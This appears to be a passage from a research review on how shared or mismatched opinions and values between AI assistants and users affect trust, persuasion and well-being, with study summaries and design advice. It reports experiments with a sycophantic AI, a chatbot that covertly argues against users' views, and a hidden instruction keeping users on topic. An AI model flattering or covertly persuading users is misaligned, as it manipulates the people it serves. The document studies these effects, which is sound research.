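In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by randomly assigning what the AI argued, though they studied opinions and personality rather than values. They measured 1,000 UK adults' extroversion and each person's opinion on one of five topics, including space exploration, animal research and higher taxes on the rich. Each person then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which the researchers had told to argue for or against a motion and to act like an extrovert or an introvert.

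Their regression results give these average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for people one point from the midpoint of the opinion or personality scale.

| Participant | AI with the same opinion or personality | AI with the opposite one |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of the motion | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Against the motion | 3.67 | 3.08 |
| Extrovert | 3.39 | 3.56 |
| Introvert | 3.17 | 3.47 |

Participants trusted the AI about half a point more when it shared their opinion. This held for both supporters and opponents of the motion, so the difference can't be due to one side trusting AI more. Sharing the participant's personality did not raise trust and may have lowered it slightly. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted AI about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted AI less than extroverts did. The researchers suggest that introverts may find it hard to keep a conversation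 going with a reserved partner.

The standardised effect on trust was 0.22 for a shared opinion and −0.07 for a shared personality. Sharing an opinion still had a minor influence, since the regression on opinions explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

The experiment provides good evidence that a shared opinion increases trust, but weaker evidence that a shared personality doesn't. An AI's position in a debate is obvious, but its personality may not be. A language model correctly identified the AI's personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations, but the researchers did not establish whether participants noticed it. The instruction to be extroverted also changed the AI's other traits, making it more agreeable, for example.

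Sharing an opinion with the AI also raised participants' ratings of its competence by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the same model argued both sides. In the woman's experiment, a lower competence rating in the mismatched arm might therefore reflect her disagreement with the assistant rather than any mistakes it made.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when an AI approved of people's behaviour. In their live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict with GPT-4o, which treated their actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Those who got the approving version reported 8 per cent more trust in its performance and 9 per cent more in its morality, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. In a second experiment, 804 people read an AI's response to an imaginary conflict, and approval raised both kinds of trust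 by 6 per cent.

These gaps are modest for such opposite treatment, at less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 7 in the live experiment. Approval may have raised trust, condemnation may have lowered it, or both. Participants also used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the approving AI as for the condemning one. If people consider an AI fair when it takes their side, high trust in a value-matched assistant may partly result from its agreement with them. This is another reason to include a matched assistant that sometimes disagrees.

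### Facts, value judgements and human advisers

In *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, Li and Xu (2025) tested whether a difference in values affects people's willingness to seek and adopt an AI's advice on factual questions. They ran the study in China and compared AI advisers with human ones.

In the first experiment, 145 young adults read statements on social issues from a conservative adviser and an open-minded one, then said which adviser was more like them. Half believed the advisers were AIs and half believed they were people. Both groups preferred to seek advice from the more similar adviser, with a standardised effect of 0.79 in each.

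The second experiment, with 116 people, came closer to testing value mismatch. Participants filled in Schwartz's values questionnaire and saw charts comparing their values with those of two advisers, one with similar values and one with different values. They then imagined asking the advisers about factual questions and value judgements in finance, healthcare and recruitment.

The preference for the similar adviser was weaker for AIs than for humans on value judgements, but about the same for both on factual questions. This pattern was statistically significant for adopting advice (p = 0.006) and fell just short of significance for seeking it (p = 0.053). Li and Xu suggest that value judgements remind people that an AI has no real values. They warn that people may be less alert to differences in values when the adviser is an AI rather than a person.

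If that is right, experiments with human advisers would overstate how much trust the woman's assistant loses by putting her career first. Other research doesn't settle this. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found good evidence that people's trusting behaviour is similar with artificial and human partners, but ambiguous evidence on whether the trust they report is similar too. It didn't compare how people respond when each kind of partner holds different values from theirs.

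Li and Xu's participants also preferred the similar adviser on factual questions, where values should matter less. The experiment probably exaggerates this preference, because participants received no advice and knew little about the advisers beyond a chart showing which one was more like them. The woman will have weeks of experience with her assistant's factual answers, which could affect her trust more than its values do.

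### Political fact-checking bots

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) had people talk to AIs with different political leanings. It measured how much 705 Americans trusted political news headlines before and after a chatbot checked them, so the change shows reliance on the chatbot rather than trust in it. One chatbot searched left-leaning news outlets and expressed left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. In the first study, 412 people checked four headlines with each chatbot. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight headlines.

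Trust in true headlines rose by about 1 point on a five-point scale when a chatbot called them true, and trust in false headlines fell by about 0.8 points when it called them false. People also followed the chatbot when it was wrong. Trust in true headlines fell by about 1 point when it called them false. When it called false headlines true, trust in them rose by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.27 in the second.

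The researchers defined political match in two ways. Designed match depended on which chatbot a person used, while perceived match depended on where the person thought the chatbot stood politically. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose more with a matching chatbot under both definitions, but the differences were negligible (0.11 for designed match and 0.09 for perceived match, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the groups).

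Perceived match mattered more for some headlines than for others. In the researchers' model for true headlines,

effect of each extra point of distance from the chatbot = 0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

Both distances run from 0 to 6. For a headline 4 points from a person's own politics, each extra point of distance between the person and the chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1. For a headline 1 point away, it increased the gain by about 0.05. A follow-up comparison supported only the result for distant headlines, with trust rising less among people who saw the chatbot as politically distant than among those who saw it as moderately close. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines, or in the second study, where most people had chosen a chatbot that matched their politics.

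The direction of cause is also unclear in the result for distant headlines, because participants said where they thought the chatbots stood only after checking the headlines. A conservative might have decided that a chatbot was left-wing because they didn't believe its verdict favouring the Democrats. Designed match doesn't have this weakness, and it made almost no difference.

### Distrust doesn't prevent influence

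The fact-checking chatbots changed people's minds even though most participants correctly perceived the chatbots' leanings. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments called the disagreeable chatbots highly biased, but talking with them still made participants' opinions less extreme. So researchers can't treat a low trust rating as evidence that an AI had no influence.

Participants in Eder and colleagues' study rated an AI that disagreed with them as less persuasive than one that agreed, but they moved further toward the disagreeing AI's position. For people who started one point from neutral, the regression implies an average shift of about 0.35 points toward the disagreeing AI and 0.05 toward the agreeing one. The researchers suggest that AI may be unusually persuasive when it disagrees.

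Regression to the mean could produce the same difference. If each AI moves people 0.2 points toward its side, and their answers also drift 0.15 points toward neutral without any influence, the disagreeing AI will appear to move people 0.35 points (0.2 + 0.15) and the agreeing one only 0.05 (0.2 − 0.15). The experiment therefore doesn't show that disagreement makes an AI more persuasive. But if the disagreeing AI had no influence, answers must have drifted by about a third of a point within a ten-minute survey, which seems unlikely for an average of four questions.

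People may judge an AI's persuasiveness by how much they like its arguments, and they may not notice a small change in their own views. The woman could rate her assistant as biased every week and still plan more of her evenings around the management course. To detect this, researchers would have to record her plans as well as her ratings and compare both with those of family-first people in the matched arm.

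## Measuring well-being and life satisfaction

Researchers need to measure several kinds of well-being separately. A woman who puts family first might enjoy talking with an AI assistant that values achievement, worry about her career for the rest of the week, and still think her life is going well. If researchers asked her only how she felt, her answer would depend on the period she had in mind.

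| What researchers measure | What people rate | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | How pleasant or unpleasant they feel | This moment |
| General well-being | How often they have felt calm, cheerful or interested in things | Usually the last two weeks |
| Distress | How often symptoms such as low mood or constant worry have bothered them | Usually the last two weeks |
| Life satisfaction | How good their life is as a whole | No fixed period |

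The WHO-5 index, a questionnaire from the World Health Organization, measures general well-being with five positive statements, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed." People rate how often each one was true over the last two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Researchers add up the ratings and multiply the total by 4 to get a score from 0 to 100. For example, someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 3 and 4 has a total of 15 and a score of 60.

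*Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, gives 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change. Average differences between an experiment's arms are usually much smaller. For instance, if scores have a standard deviation of 20, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points.

A WHO-5 score collected straight after a conversation mostly reflects the two weeks before it. *Experimental Testing of the Affective Consequences of Nostalgia* relied on this when it treated scores collected only after the experimental session as a measure of participants' usual well-being. In a study of value mismatch, participants should fill in the WHO-5 before the first conversation, and again only after they have used the assistant for at least two weeks.

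Distress scales measure symptoms instead. The PHQ-2 has two questions on depression and the GAD-2 has two on anxiety. On either scale, a score of 3 or more out of 6 suggests that someone may need help. Distress overlaps with low well-being. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a trial with people leaving psychiatric care, cites a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and a longer depression questionnaire. But most people in a general sample report few symptoms, so a distress scale can show that they have got worse but has little room to show improvement, while the WHO-5 can detect both.

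The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, consists of five statements about life as a whole. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with each one, for example that their life is close to their ideal or that they would change almost nothing if they could live it again. Total scores range from 5 to 35.

Of these outcomes, life satisfaction is the least likely to change in a short study. Someone judging her whole life will probably think about her health, marriage, income and friendships, and two months of conversations usually leave most of those unchanged. An assistant can worsen her mood for an evening much sooner than it can affect her marriage. Finding no change in life satisfaction after a few weeks is therefore only weak evidence about what would happen over several years.

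### Following an AI's personal advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether advice from an AI affects people's well-being. They recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults, who chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

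In eight of the nine conditions, participants discussed a personal problem with the AI. These conditions covered every combination of whether the AI's instructions emphasised safety, asked it to give concrete advice, and included personal details about the participant. In the ninth condition, the control, participants talked about their hobbies or interests. Participants filled in well-being questionnaires before and straight after the conversation, and about 95 per cent did so again two to three weeks later.

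At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of people in the eight advice conditions reported that they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the control condition. Part of this gap may exist because the AI gave less advice in the control condition, where it talked about hobbies. Giving the AI personal details raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People followed advice that an AI grader had rated as high-stakes in more than 60 per cent of cases, so they did not seem to be more careful when more was at stake. All these figures are self-reported, so some people may have exaggerated or misremembered what they did.

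The effect on well-being was small and brief. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5 and scales for mood, sleep, depression and anxiety, into a single score. Straight after the conversation, this score was 0.09 lower in the advice conditions than in the control condition, on a scale where 1 is roughly a standard deviation. Two to three weeks later, it was 0.02 lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

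The immediate reduction in well-being reported in the abstract is relative to people who had talked about hobbies, whose well-being had briefly risen. The combined score also makes the result harder to interpret because it mixes questions about the present moment with questions about recent weeks, and a twenty-minute conversation can't change how someone slept last week. The gap of 0.09 may therefore reflect a larger difference in mood, diluted by answers that the conversation was unlikely to affect.

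People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up than those who didn't. For advice about hobbies, the difference was 0.17. The researchers suggest that people already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, so the 0.11 difference may not mean that the advice helped.

Averages can hide harm to a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many participants had crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety, or whose symptoms had clearly worsened. About 6 to 8 per cent had in each condition, and the rates were similar for people who had asked the AI for personal advice and people who had talked about hobbies. Without the hobbies group for comparison, the researchers might have attributed these cases to the AI.

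Everyone in the trial talked with an AI, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Suppose well-being in both groups returned to where it started. Both kinds of conversation helped if people without an AI would have ended up 0.1 lower over the same weeks, and both did harm if those people would have ended up 0.1 higher, but the difference between the groups would be zero either way. The trial supports the conclusion that personal advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies. The paper's full title makes the broader claim that the advice "does not improve their well-being."

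### Four weeks with a friendlier or more distant AI

A single conversation can't show how talking with an AI every day affects people. Kirk and colleagues studied this in the four-week trial for which they had built and calibrated their steering vector. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults, about 400 per group, to an AI with one of five levels of relationship-seeking. These levels were set by steering multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and gave half of them an AI that remembered earlier conversations.

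Participants talked with the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation. On Fridays, they also answered questions about their attachment to it. Before the first conversation and after the last, they completed questionnaires on well-being (the WHO-5), depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired somewhat of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones. A one-day study would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking versions.

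Attachment grew over the same period. The researchers measured it mainly by how sad people felt that the week's conversations had ended. This sadness was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, which may be partly because participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. But people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on.

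Attachment also rose while liking fell in 23 per cent of individual participants, a pattern Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency. They sorted people only by the direction of these two trends, so someone could fall into this group after very small changes, and being in it isn't the same as a clinical diagnosis.

The relationship-seeking versions also left people in a slightly better mood after conversations, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit faded over the month, and the versions had no detectable effect on longer-term well-being. For emotional health, which combined general well-being with depression and anxiety, the difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness and social contact, it was 0.04 (interval −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow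 intervals are good evidence that any effect over four weeks was very small. The trial did not include a separate life satisfaction scale.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. To find out whether emotional conversations had harmed people or policy conversations had helped them, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study, who had a single conversation with the AI and answered the same questionnaires about a month later. Emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations higher in the policy group than in this comparison group, and only 0.01 higher in the emotional group. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations are a missed opportunity to improve emotional health and do not directly harm it.

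But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Both samples came from the same pool, but people willing to talk with an AI every weekday for a month may have more free time or steadier routines than people who take part in one session. The researchers adjusted for people's earlier well-being, but that doesn't remove every such difference. The trial therefore gives strong evidence about the effects of the kind of AI people talked with, but much weaker evidence about whether a month of talking with one is better than hardly talking with one at all. The reported interval for the policy result, from 0.08 to 0.25, also isn't centred on the estimate of 0.09, so at least one of these figures is probably a misprint.

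*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

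An early version of the paper reported several differences between the conditions, but the revised version reports no significant effects of condition on these outcomes. Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes, regardless of condition. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required, this correlation doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. People who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

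### Comparing AI use with ordinary life

In a French trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly assigned adults either to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. The other trials lack this comparison. The conversations lowered life satisfaction, which is evidence that it can change within a month. They also increased loneliness and depressive feelings, and people assigned to them ate more dinners alone.

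Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a trial with 12,365 participants. Those assigned to talk with an AI enjoyed the conversations but, as in other cases, were no better off for having them.

The large sample probably explains why the researchers could detect a change in life satisfaction, which they measured with a single question answered from 0 to 10. They calculated in their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), that 8,000 people completing both surveys would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.12 points if answers have a standard deviation of 2. The paper's abstract doesn't state how far life satisfaction fell, so the change may be statistically clear but too small for most people to notice.

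The decline may not be specific to AI, either. The researchers asked people to talk about personal matters every day but gave the control group no comparable task, such as keeping a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, in which people repeatedly go over their problems without solving them. Keeping a diary could have the same effect. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of first-year students in which texting another student reduced loneliness, but chatting with a supportive chatbot worked no better than keeping a journal.

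The British trials also suggest that the subject of a conversation affects well-being. People felt slightly worse after discussing personal problems than after discussing hobbies, and a month of emotional conversations left people slightly worse off than a month of policy debates. The woman's evening conversations are meant to be personal, so her well-being might decline a little even with an assistant that shares her values.

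Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. They had both groups give up AI to limit demand effects and the risk that more people would drop out of one group than the other.

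Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and people in the two-week group had more in-person contact with others. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly, so researchers would have missed the effect on loneliness if they had measured only general well-being. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after the ban ended, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so AI may affect loneliness even when people don't use it for company.

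### How a mismatch could affect well-being

These trials varied the topic, the AI's manner or how much people used it. None of them assigned people an AI whose values differed from their own. Their results help researchers choose measures and judge how large an effect to expect, but can't show whether a mismatch in values would make people's lives better or worse. A mismatch could do either in several ways, and each should show up in different measures.

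| How the mismatch could affect the woman | Example | Measures most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Another argument about Sunday lunch leaves her irritated | Mood before and after each conversation |
| Feeling misunderstood | She explains why her mother matters, and the assistant returns to the course | Weekly ratings of how well it understands her, and a loneliness scale |
| Useful challenge | An annoying question makes her realise that she wants more time for herself | Mood after conversations, and the WHO-5 some weeks later |
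| Advice that serves the wrong goals | She studies at weekends and sees less of her mother | Her choices, satisfaction with family life, and later life satisfaction |
| A changed standard | She begins to think of her current job as a failure | Life satisfaction compared with the WHO-5, and satisfaction with work |

Friction with the AI should be the first effect to appear and may also be the first to fade. Kirk and colleagues' participants warmed to the more distant versions of the AI over a month, and people might get used to an assistant with different priorities in the same way. Measuring mood only at the end of the study would miss early irritation. Researchers need mood ratings both before and after each conversation, since a participant may arrive in a bad mood because of something at work.

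Feeling misunderstood could matter more for loneliness than for mood. In experiments that Knowledge at Wharton describes, people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a chatbot that was helpful, empathetic and friendly. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect, and a useless one had none. These chatbots differed in how they treated people, not in their values. The part of Hegemann and colleagues' Perceived Value Alignment Scale about understanding would help show whether a participant feels misunderstood or simply disagrees with the assistant. If people in the mismatched arm end up lonelier than those in the matched arm, researchers would need an arm without an AI to tell whether the mismatch made people lonelier or the match made them less lonely.

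A useful challenge would lower mood at first and improve well-being later. Luettgau and colleagues found something like the initial drop in mood when people discussed personal problems, but no later benefit. But their participants had only one conversation, and the AI was not trying to make them reconsider their priorities. To look for a delayed benefit, researchers could ask participants before the study to name a problem they want to resolve, then ask some weeks after the last conversation whether they have made progress. Participants should judge for themselves what counts as progress, because an outsider's definition would reflect the outsider's values.

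Bad advice is harder to detect with well-being scales, because it may seriously affect only a few people. Suppose the mismatched assistant leads one person in ten to make a choice that lowers their life satisfaction by half a standard deviation, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations

That is slightly less than the French trial could reliably detect with 8,000 people. A study with a few hundred participants would almost certainly find no difference in average life satisfaction, even though some participants had been noticeably harmed.

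Researchers should therefore record what people do. Fréget and colleagues counted meals eaten alone and meetings with friends and relatives, and planned to ask about satisfaction with partners, family and friends. Satisfaction with relationships may change sooner than satisfaction with life as a whole, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of sycophantic AI. For the woman, researchers could count visits to her mother and evenings spent on courses, then ask how satisfied she is with her family life and her work. Fewer visits wouldn't prove that she is worse off, because she may have wanted more time to herself, but her ratings would help researchers judge whether the change was good for her.

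In experiments on values, there is a specific problem that the woman could become less content with an unchanged life because her standard for judging it had changed, for example if she came to care more about achievement. The Satisfaction with Life Scale should detect this, since people answer it by comparing their lives with an ideal. The WHO-5 doesn't involve that comparison, so a drop in life satisfaction with no drop in WHO-5 scores would fit this explanation, especially if she became less satisfied with her work but not with her family life. Researchers could also ask her to describe her ideal life before and after the study, and have raters who don't know which assistant she used judge which values she emphasized each time.

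The effects of friction and useful challenge could also cancel each other out in the average, but measuring at different times makes this less likely. In a two-month study, participants could rate their mood before and after each conversation, and every Friday they could rate how well the assistant understands them. They could complete the WHO-5, a distress scale and a loneliness scale at the start, after four weeks and after eight, each time before that day's conversation. Researchers need to measure life satisfaction at the start, at the end and again several months later, when any new job or neglected friendship has had time to affect how people judge their lives.

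## Keeping the conversations going for weeks

One evening with the achievement-minded assistant would probably have little effect on the woman who puts family first, but she talks with it 60 times. A long experiment can show whether small effects accumulate, whether she gets used to the assistant and stops responding to it (habituation), and how fast any change fades once the conversations stop. But over two months she may also skip evenings, drop out or take her questions to another chatbot.

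### How effects build up and fade

The total effect depends heavily on how much of each evening's influence survives until the next. In an invented example, every conversation raises the importance the woman gives to achievement by 0.02 standard deviations, and 90 per cent of the shift she has built up remains the following evening. After *n* conversations,

total shift = 0.02 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

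That comes to 0.13 after 10 evenings and 0.18 after 20. It never passes 0.2, because at that level she loses as much between conversations as she gains from each one. If nothing faded, 60 evenings would add up to 1.2. A week after the last conversation, about half of the 0.2 would remain.

Habituation can produce a similar plateau. She may take the remarks about her career seriously for three weeks and then stop paying attention to them, much as participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial tired of the friendlier AI. Weekly surveys during the conversations can't distinguish the two explanations, but surveys after the conversations end can. Her shift will keep shrinking if it was fading between evenings, but it should stay roughly the same if she had only stopped paying attention.

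How quickly the effects of a conversation fade varies a lot between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o still had 36 to 42 per cent of its immediate effect on political opinions a month later. Rahman and colleagues observed a gap in value priorities that had closed by the next task. The moral judgments that Teng and colleagues studied had not moved back after two weeks, though regression to the mean may explain some of that. Because these rates differ so much, nobody can work out the effect of 60 conversations from the effect of one.

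Some changes come simply from using an AI repeatedly. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had no personal information about some participants, summaries of earlier conversations with others, and a profile from a long questionnaire for the rest. Repeated exposure changed how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. The woman's trust in her assistant could likewise change over two months for reasons unrelated to its values, so the experiment needs to test whether trust changes differently in the matched arm.

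### What goes wrong over several weeks

| Problem | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Missed conversations | The logs have gaps, and the number of conversations per person falls from week to week |
| Differential attrition | Different shares of each arm answer the last survey, or the people who remain in each arm had different first scores |
| Use of other chatbots | Participants report conversations elsewhere, and some subjects disappear from their transcripts |
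| A change to the model | Replies to a fixed set of test messages change from one date onward |
| Values that never surface | Raters can't tell from the transcripts which assistant a participant had |

Akbulut and colleagues kept each day's session open for 22 hours, sent three reminders and excluded anyone who still missed it. The 992 people in their data each had five conversations, 4,960 in total. Excluding people this way avoids missing data, but in a study of mismatched values it would remove everyone who skipped a session because the assistant had annoyed them. It's better to let people miss conversations and still invite them to the final survey.

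A study can lose most of its participants even on a light schedule. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) asked Italian adults to discuss one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished and 770 passed the quality checks. The others had started only about one conversation each on average, so most of the loss came early. The published dataset covers only those 770 people, 29 per cent of those who registered, so research that uses it to study how opinions develop is limited to people who were willing to keep going.

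Dropout is a bigger problem when it differs between arms. Suppose each arm starts with 200 family-first people, of whom 150 have a centred achievement score of −1.2 and 50 especially devoted people have a score of −2.0. The average is −1.4. If those 50 leave the mismatched arm because they can't stand its achievement-minded assistant, that arm will average −1.2 while the matched arm still averages −1.4. Achievement will appear to have become 0.2 points more important in the mismatched arm, although nobody's values have changed.

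Comparing the first scores of the people who stayed would reveal that problem. But it wouldn't reveal that people left because the assistant was making them unhappy, since their first survey answers may have been like everyone else's. Equal dropout rates don't rule out these problems either, because different kinds of people may leave each arm. The best protection is to keep surveying people who have stopped the conversations. Paying people to finish also reduces dropout, but it keeps some of them talking to an assistant they would have stopped using outside the study.

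Participants' use of other chatbots is harder to control. If the woman finds it tiresome to talk to her assistant about her mother, she may ask ChatGPT about Sunday lunch instead, and her transcripts will contain plenty about her career and hardly anything about her family. If participants in both arms do this equally, their experiences become more alike and the measured effect shrinks. If those in the mismatched arm do it more, researchers learn something about how people cope with a mismatch but lose some of the exposure they wanted to study. They could block other assistants, as Zhao and colleagues did, but asking participants each week which assistants they used, and for what, interferes less with ordinary life.

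A provider may also update its model halfway through a study. People who joined early would have had more weeks with the old version than people who joined late. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, for experiments they ran between January and April 2026, although the model was old by then. A pilot of more than one session can catch other faults before they affect the whole study. During a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations and rewrote its instructions in every arm.

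Finally, as the requests in WildChat suggested, people may rarely talk about anything that brings out the assistant's values. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which emotional support made up 43.1 per cent of conversations when the researchers set personal topics, but only 9.6 per cent when people could choose the topic. Carrillo and colleagues fixed the topic for all four weeks and added a hidden instruction to participants' messages telling the model never to let them change the subject. That guarantees exposure, but hardly anyone uses an assistant that way. Researchers could instead set a topic on one or two evenings a week and leave the rest open.

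### When the topic seldom comes up

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in an eight-week experiment. In the first group, a chatbot covertly argued against the participant's earlier view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

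Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-choice question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, which means the difference between arms as assigned, whether or not participants received the intended conversations. It includes people who never mentioned the policy, whom the chatbot had no chance to persuade. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, draw on an older distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In the eight-week experiment,

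effect across everyone = share who received the argument × average effect on those who received it

The abstract doesn't give that share. If the topic came up for a fifth of participants, an overall effect of 0.034 would mean an average effect of 0.17 (0.034 / 0.2) among those participants. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumed share for whom the topic came up | Average effect among them (SD) |
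|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

If the topic came up for 10 per cent of participants, covert argument worked about as well on the people it reached as the open conversation did. If the topic came up for everyone, covert argument hardly worked at all. Researchers who run long trials of this kind should therefore publish the share of participants for whom the topic came up.

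The calculation assumes that the chatbot had no effect on people who never raised the policy, which is reasonable if it otherwise behaved normally. It also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.03 in the overall effect would become an error of 0.15 in the effect among the fifth of participants who did raise it.

Researchers could avoid the calculation by comparing people in the modified arm who raised the policy with people in the unmodified arm who also raised it. Using the whole unmodified arm wouldn't work, because people who discuss economic policy with a chatbot probably follow politics more closely than those who don't. If the two chatbots behave alike until the subject first comes up, the assignment can't affect who raises it. That condition fails for the woman's assistant, which brings up achievement unprompted.

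The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have had little time to fade. If it faded as quickly as the effect of GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, about 0.13 to 0.15 would remain after a month, which is still around four times the covert effect.

Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Their argument is convincing for policies that people seldom discuss with a chatbot. It is less reassuring about values, because someone who tells an assistant about her day gives it a chance to influence her almost every evening. The experiment also measured attitudes to only one policy, whereas an assistant that affects a person's priorities could slightly influence many decisions.

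### Three weeks of agreement or challenge

No long trial has varied whether the AI shared people's values. The closest thing to a test of sustained disagreement is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, one of five experiments in their paper on sycophantic AI. It varied how the AI responded to people's views, whatever values those views expressed.

The researchers recruited 1,400 American adults, representative of the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had four conversations a week, each on a topic they chose from a list of 16. The researchers had written these personal topics around possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

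One of the paper's single-session experiments suggests why a longer trial was worth running. After discussing a personal situation with the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them than people who had talked with the neutral AI did (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.26). These were predictions about a conversation that hadn't happened, so they couldn't show how people's relationships would change.

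In a three-week experiment, people usually preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted. People who used the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral AI (*d* = 0.20).

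They didn't spend less time with other people, though, so a study that asked only about that would have found no difference. They also didn't feel significantly less understood by other people, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in intellectual humility.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an AI that understands people effortlessly makes human relationships look worse by comparison. People who talked with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for those who talked with the neutral AI. In a statistical analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41 per cent of the effect on social satisfaction. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so the analysis doesn't establish that this feeling caused the dissatisfaction. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory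 outcome, though preregistered. Because the comparison is with the neutral AI, some of the difference could come from neutral conversations making people more satisfied.

An assistant that values family and always understands why the woman puts her mother first might likewise make her brother seem slow to understand. This is another reason for a study of mismatched values to include a group that doesn't talk with an AI.

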